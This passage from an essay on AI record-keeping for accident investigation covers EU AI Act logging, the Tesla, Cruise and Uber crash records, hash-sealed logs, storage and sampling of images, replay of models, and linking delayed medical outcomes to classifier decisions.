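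A detailed log of the machine may still omit the human review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. The legal claim is debatable because Article 12 is so general, but the practical point is sound. Investigators could explain why a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus in January 2026 because they knew what question the car had sent to its remote worker and how the worker had answered. A log of only the car's sensors and movements would have made the event look like a software fault.

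### Who controls the record

A company that holds the only copy of a record can delay releasing it, lose it or edit it. Cruise, for example, failed to disclose the full course of its 2023 crash. Another example is a Florida lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, in which the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding or losing data from the car. A specialist working for them recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not believed the data existed. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

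Whatever Tesla's intentions, the victims' side should not have needed a specialist to recover evidence the car had collected. After any serious crash, the vehicle could automatically send a copy of its data to an independent body as well as the manufacturer.

A cheaper protection is to seal the records with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash will almost certainly change too. The calculation for each new record can also include the previous record's hash, so that if a record is removed, the hashes after it no longer match. If the company sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it can't later rewrite earlier records without detection, and the regulator doesn't have to store the images. However, sealing can't reveal an event that the system failed to record.

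Records can also be lost by accident. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the crew's conversation from the emergency, because it kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time.

### Storage, selection and privacy

Keeping everything takes a lot of storage. If each camera image takes up 5 MB and the runway system processes ten a second, a two-minute approach produces 6 GB. A fleet making 200,000 such approaches a year would produce 1,200 TB. The other fields might take up only 1 KB per output, or about 240 GB a year for the fleet, so there is little reason to discard them.

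If the developer saves images only when the monitor raises an alarm, the archive will leave out the errors the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 90 of 100 errors. The archive would contain those 90 and none of the other ten, so the monitor would seem to have caught every error. A random 1% of the accepted images would probably include none of the ten.

A better arrangement is to keep all images for a month, which would take about 100 terabytes, and compare the outputs with satellite positioning during that time. The developer could then keep every image with a large discrepancy, an alarm or a disagreement with the pilot, plus a random sample of the rest. The developer should keep a larger sample at runways where satellite positioning is unreliable.

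Privacy is a more serious objection. The video that revealed the Tempe driver's distraction also recorded her face throughout her shift. Pilots may speak less freely if their employer can listen to them, and international aviation rules restrict the release of cockpit voice recordings partly for that reason. One compromise would be to log the direction of a driver's gaze continuously but save video only around an alarm or a crash. Gaze-tracking software makes mistakes, so an investigator would still need some video to check it.

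### When replay gives a different answer

Investigators often want to rerun the model on the recorded input. Rao and colleagues write that AI systems typically don't behave identically when given the same input again, although their report is mainly about generative AI. A runway detector with a frozen model should vary much less. It may still give slightly different results on another processor, because the calculations can run in a different order, which can change how numbers are rounded.

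Missing history is a bigger problem. The software in Tempe predicted the pedestrian's path partly from her earlier positions, so a replay of one moment could not have reproduced its prediction. The record must also include the preceding seconds of input or the software's stored state. Developers can check that the record is complete before an accident by replaying a random sample of ordinary approaches each month. If the replayed positions don't match the original ones, something is missing from the record.

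Replay can also test a repair. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version correctly identified the pedestrian at a distance of about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before that time. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed braking.

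This is reasonable evidence that the repair addressed this crash, but weaker evidence about other crashes, because Uber ran the test itself and used the case that had exposed the fault. The recorded data was also usable only until the new software braked. After that, the car's sensors would have observed the pedestrian from different distances, so the rest of the event required simulation.

### Outcomes that arrive months later

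The runway record can be complete within minutes, but the outcome of a medical decision may not be known for a year. This delay makes a single decision hard to trace, just as it makes drift hard to detect. If a clinic deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, the record may be gone before anyone discovers a missed melanoma. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which arguably means keeping these logs longer, but data protection law discourages clinics from keeping photographs of patients indefinitely.

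The clinic also needs a way to connect the outcome to the original decision, such as a case number that follows the patient. This is difficult if the patient moves to another hospital. Incomplete links can hide a decline in the classifier's performance, such as the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in the earlier example. If biopsies confirm the 80 melanomas it flags out of 100, but the clinic learns of only ten of the 20 it misses, the clinic will calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, which is almost the same as the original 90%.

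The clinic should therefore report both the sensitivity and the number of cases it lost track of, and should not count those patients as healthy. A national cancer registry could supply many of the missing outcomes if the law allowed the clinic to match its case numbers to the registry's records.

### When an explanation is not the cause

Some developers add an explanation to each output, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced the model. EASA's *Concept Paper* separates explanations for use after operation from those for people using the system, which is sensible because investigators, unlike pilots, have time to test an explanation.

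An explanation can be plausible but wrong, so it needs testing. For the runway output, the map might highlight the runway's edges, which would reassure most readers but would not show whether haze had blurred one edge and shifted the model's estimate by a degree. Human explanations need the same caution. The driver in Tempe said she had been paying attention to the tablet, but her account did not match its log.

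To test the haze explanation, the developer could digitally remove only the haze from the stored image and run model 3.2 again. If the 35 m error disappeared, haze would be the likely cause. But the editing might also have sharpened the runway markings or removed a shadow, so the developer should compare the result with real images of the same runway in clear air.
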